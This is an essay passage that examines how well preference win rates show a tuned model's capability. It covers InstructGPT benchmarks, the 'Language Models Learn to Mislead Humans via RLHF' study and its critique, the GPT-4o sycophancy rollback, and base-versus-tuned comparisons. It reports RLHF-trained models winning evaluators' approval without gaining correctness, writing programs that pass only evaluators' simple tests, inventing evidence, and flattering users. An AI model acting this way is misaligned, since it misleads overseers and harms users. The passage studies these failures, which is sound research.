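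These tests have a format bias of their own. The program scores SQuADv2 and DROP with F1, which combines two shares: how many of the answer's words appear in the reference, and how many of the reference's words appear in the answer. One DROP question asks which age group in a city was the second largest, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that writes "People aged 25 to 44 were second, at 15.3%" is right, and a customer might prefer the full sentence. But only three of its nine words match, so

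F1 = 2 × (3/9 × 3/3) / (3/9 + 3/3) = 0.5

and the correct answer gets half marks. A bare "25 to 44" gets full marks.

Cutting every written answer at the first line break also removed the extra questions that GPT-3 tends to add, one of its most obvious faults to a labeler. A model that began with an introductory line would have lost its whole answer. The scoring rules therefore helped the base model, much as the labelers' rules helped the tuned one.

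Format matters a great deal on DROP. InstructGPT was 12 points behind GPT-3 without examples, but only 2 points behind with them. A few examples can't have taught it much arithmetic, but they could easily have shown it that the answers should be short phrases. Format is a less convincing explanation for translation, where the test requires a full sentence and InstructGPT stayed 3 points behind. It may have lost some ability to translate, or it may have translated more freely, which would lower its score because the scoring favors wording close to the reference.

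HellaSwag and RTE avoid the problem of long answers because the model only chooses among fixed options. InstructGPT's 15-point lead over GPT-3 on RTE is too large to be chance, even with only 277 questions, and the SFT model also beat GPT-3 on that test, scoring 70%. These RTE results are the best evidence in the table for the capability claim. However, GPT-3 may have favored one answer, "yes" or "no", regardless of the passage, which would lower its score even if it understood the passages equally well.

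The same tests strengthen the case that the 1.3B InstructGPT was less capable than the 175B GPT-3. Examples raised its DROP score from 14.7 to 23.9, but GPT-3 scored 35.3 with examples, so format alone doesn't explain the smaller model's low score without them. On HellaSwag, where answer length doesn't matter, the smaller model scored 56% with examples and GPT-3 scored 79%.

The large InstructGPT did much better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common falsehoods. When the models' prompts included six example questions and answers, a separate model trained to judge the test rated 69% of the large InstructGPT's answers both truthful and informative, compared with 25% of GPT-3's. The 1.3B InstructGPT scored only 29%, so greater truthfulness of this kind can't explain much of labelers' preference for its answers over GPT-3's.

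### Large changes that labelers hardly noticed

OpenAI also tested a version of InstructGPT trained without GPT-3's pretraining text mixed into RLHF. With examples in the prompt, the 175B model trained without this text scored 52.0 on SQuADv2 and 26.6 on translation, compared with InstructGPT's 69.9 and 36.8. But Ouyang and colleagues report that adding the text made no large difference to labelers' preferences.

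An 18-point change in reading comprehension therefore had little effect on the win rate. A likely reason is that only 2.6% of the customers' prompts asked questions about a supplied text. The loss may not have mattered to the typical customer, but a model's win rate can hold steady while the model gets much worse at something other people need.

In the same study, the SFT model made up information in 7.8% of its answers to tasks based on a supplied text, and InstructGPT did so in 17.2%, according to OpenAI's announcement. Reinforcement learning seems to have more than doubled the rate. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model nearly three quarters of the time, even though the labeling rules put truthfulness first.

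The SFT model had learned from brief demonstrations, which may explain why it made fewer false claims, since a short answer contains fewer claims that could be false. Only about 12% of the test prompts were of this kind, so labelers could have preferred the SFT model on all of them and still favored InstructGPT overall. Even so, a customer who mainly needed faithful summaries might have been better off with the SFT model.

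### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more convincing to human evaluators without making them more correct. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

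The researchers recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering for the first task, and 10 students who knew Python for the second. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an argument, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

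The researchers tried two reward models for RLHF on the stories, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
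|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose each time, but correctness barely changed. After one version of the training, evaluators judging the stories were wrong more than half the time. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both models and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they hadn't become careless.

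For one programming problem, the program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58% of the full set of tests, and the one it wrote after RLHF passed 27%. The later program was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, all of which it passed. On the stories, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. This goes beyond the earlier finding that confident wording hides errors, because here training changed the arguments and programs themselves.

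Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems with the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found from the code that the model received only about the first 500 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from these excerpts. The reward models received none of the story text, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right.

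Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Arena votes as the source of reward. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept their other changes but returned to the shortened stories and again hid the text from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. Most of the gain therefore came from supplying the full stories. They report that Wen and colleagues consider limited information a realistic part of human evaluation.

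They did not rerun the human evaluation, the programming task, or the other story task. Shortened text affected only about a third of the programming problems, so the programming result is less doubtful, though a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The results still show that people's approval can rise without any gain in correctness, at least when the reward can't detect correctness, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect.

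The comparison with InstructGPT is also indirect. Wen and colleagues started with two models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so their experiment is more like comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model than with GPT-3. Another difference is that OpenAI's reward model received the whole prompt. The result mainly weakens the inference from a high win rate to greater capability. It also weakens the usefulness claim, but only for tasks where customers can't easily check the answer.

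### The GPT-4o update that users liked

All of these evaluators were judging on someone else's behalf. OpenAI had favorable reactions from its own users before it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it then had to withdraw. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to roll it back on April 28.

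The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the results of its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by side-by-side preferences, the same kind of evidence as InstructGPT's win rate. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

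Letting customers judge their own answers would therefore have left some doubts about InstructGPT. A person can like a reply that agrees with them and still be harmed by it, and one comparison is unlikely to reveal the harm. The GPT-4o episode is a reason not to treat preference as proof of usefulness. But it is no evidence of how far preference and usefulness diverged in 2022, because both GPT-4o versions were tuned models and OpenAI gives no figures for how much users liked the update.

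### Tasks on which base models do better

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions. They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 replies. The base model's numbers were fairly evenly spread. The tuned models returned 7 far too often, and Meta's tuned version returned it most of the time.

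A win rate can't reveal this fault. A labeler who sees one reply of "7" and another of "4" has no reason to prefer either, because both are good answers to the request. The problem appears only across many replies to the same prompt, and OpenAI's labelers compared single replies. Each 7 seems to follow the request, but the model as a whole isn't doing what the user asked, so the result counts against the intent claim as well as the capability claim.

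Predictability is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek against a program that had access to the probability of each move and played the best reply. The scores below, for models with 70 billion parameters, are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
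| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games, even with only a plain instruction and no examples. Supervised fine-tuning alone reduced performance less than the fuller training recipes did. Few people need a language model to play rock paper scissors, and a tuned model that can run code could call a random number generator. On a popular set of standard benchmarks, the tuned versions scored higher than the base model. The games show that tuning can remove an ability, but they don't show that it usually makes a model less useful.

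Poetry is closer to what OpenAI's customers wanted, since open-ended generation made up 46% of their prompts. West and Potts collected five poems on each of four topics from each of three models, which were the base model, Meta's tuned version and the full Tülu 3 model. In separate tasks, people compared pairs of poems and chose the more original, the more pleasant, or the one they preferred. They rated a base model poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant, and preferred one overall on only one topic. Across the poems, preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

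Originality is still a human judgment, and four contests are very few. But the experiment shows that the same people would favor the tuned models if asked which poem they preferred and the base model if asked which was more original. Preference is the right measure for a customer who wants a pleasant verse for a birthday card. A poet looking for an unexpected line might choose the base model, which an ordinary win rate would rank lower.

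*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) is a larger study of how well base and tuned models from 23 families predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, including bargaining, negotiation and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Base models received prompts as plain text and tuned models received them as chat messages, which avoids much of the unfairness of giving GPT-3 bare instructions. The base model predicted the decisions better in 213 comparisons, almost ten times the number in which the tuned model did.

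In single-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own move. Tuning may therefore push a model toward what a sensible player ought to do and away from what people do after several rounds of cooperation or betrayal. That would help a customer who wants advice but hurt a researcher who wants to simulate human behavior. The game results are stronger evidence against the capability claim than the poems are, because they cover many models and whether a prediction is right doesn't depend on anyone's taste.
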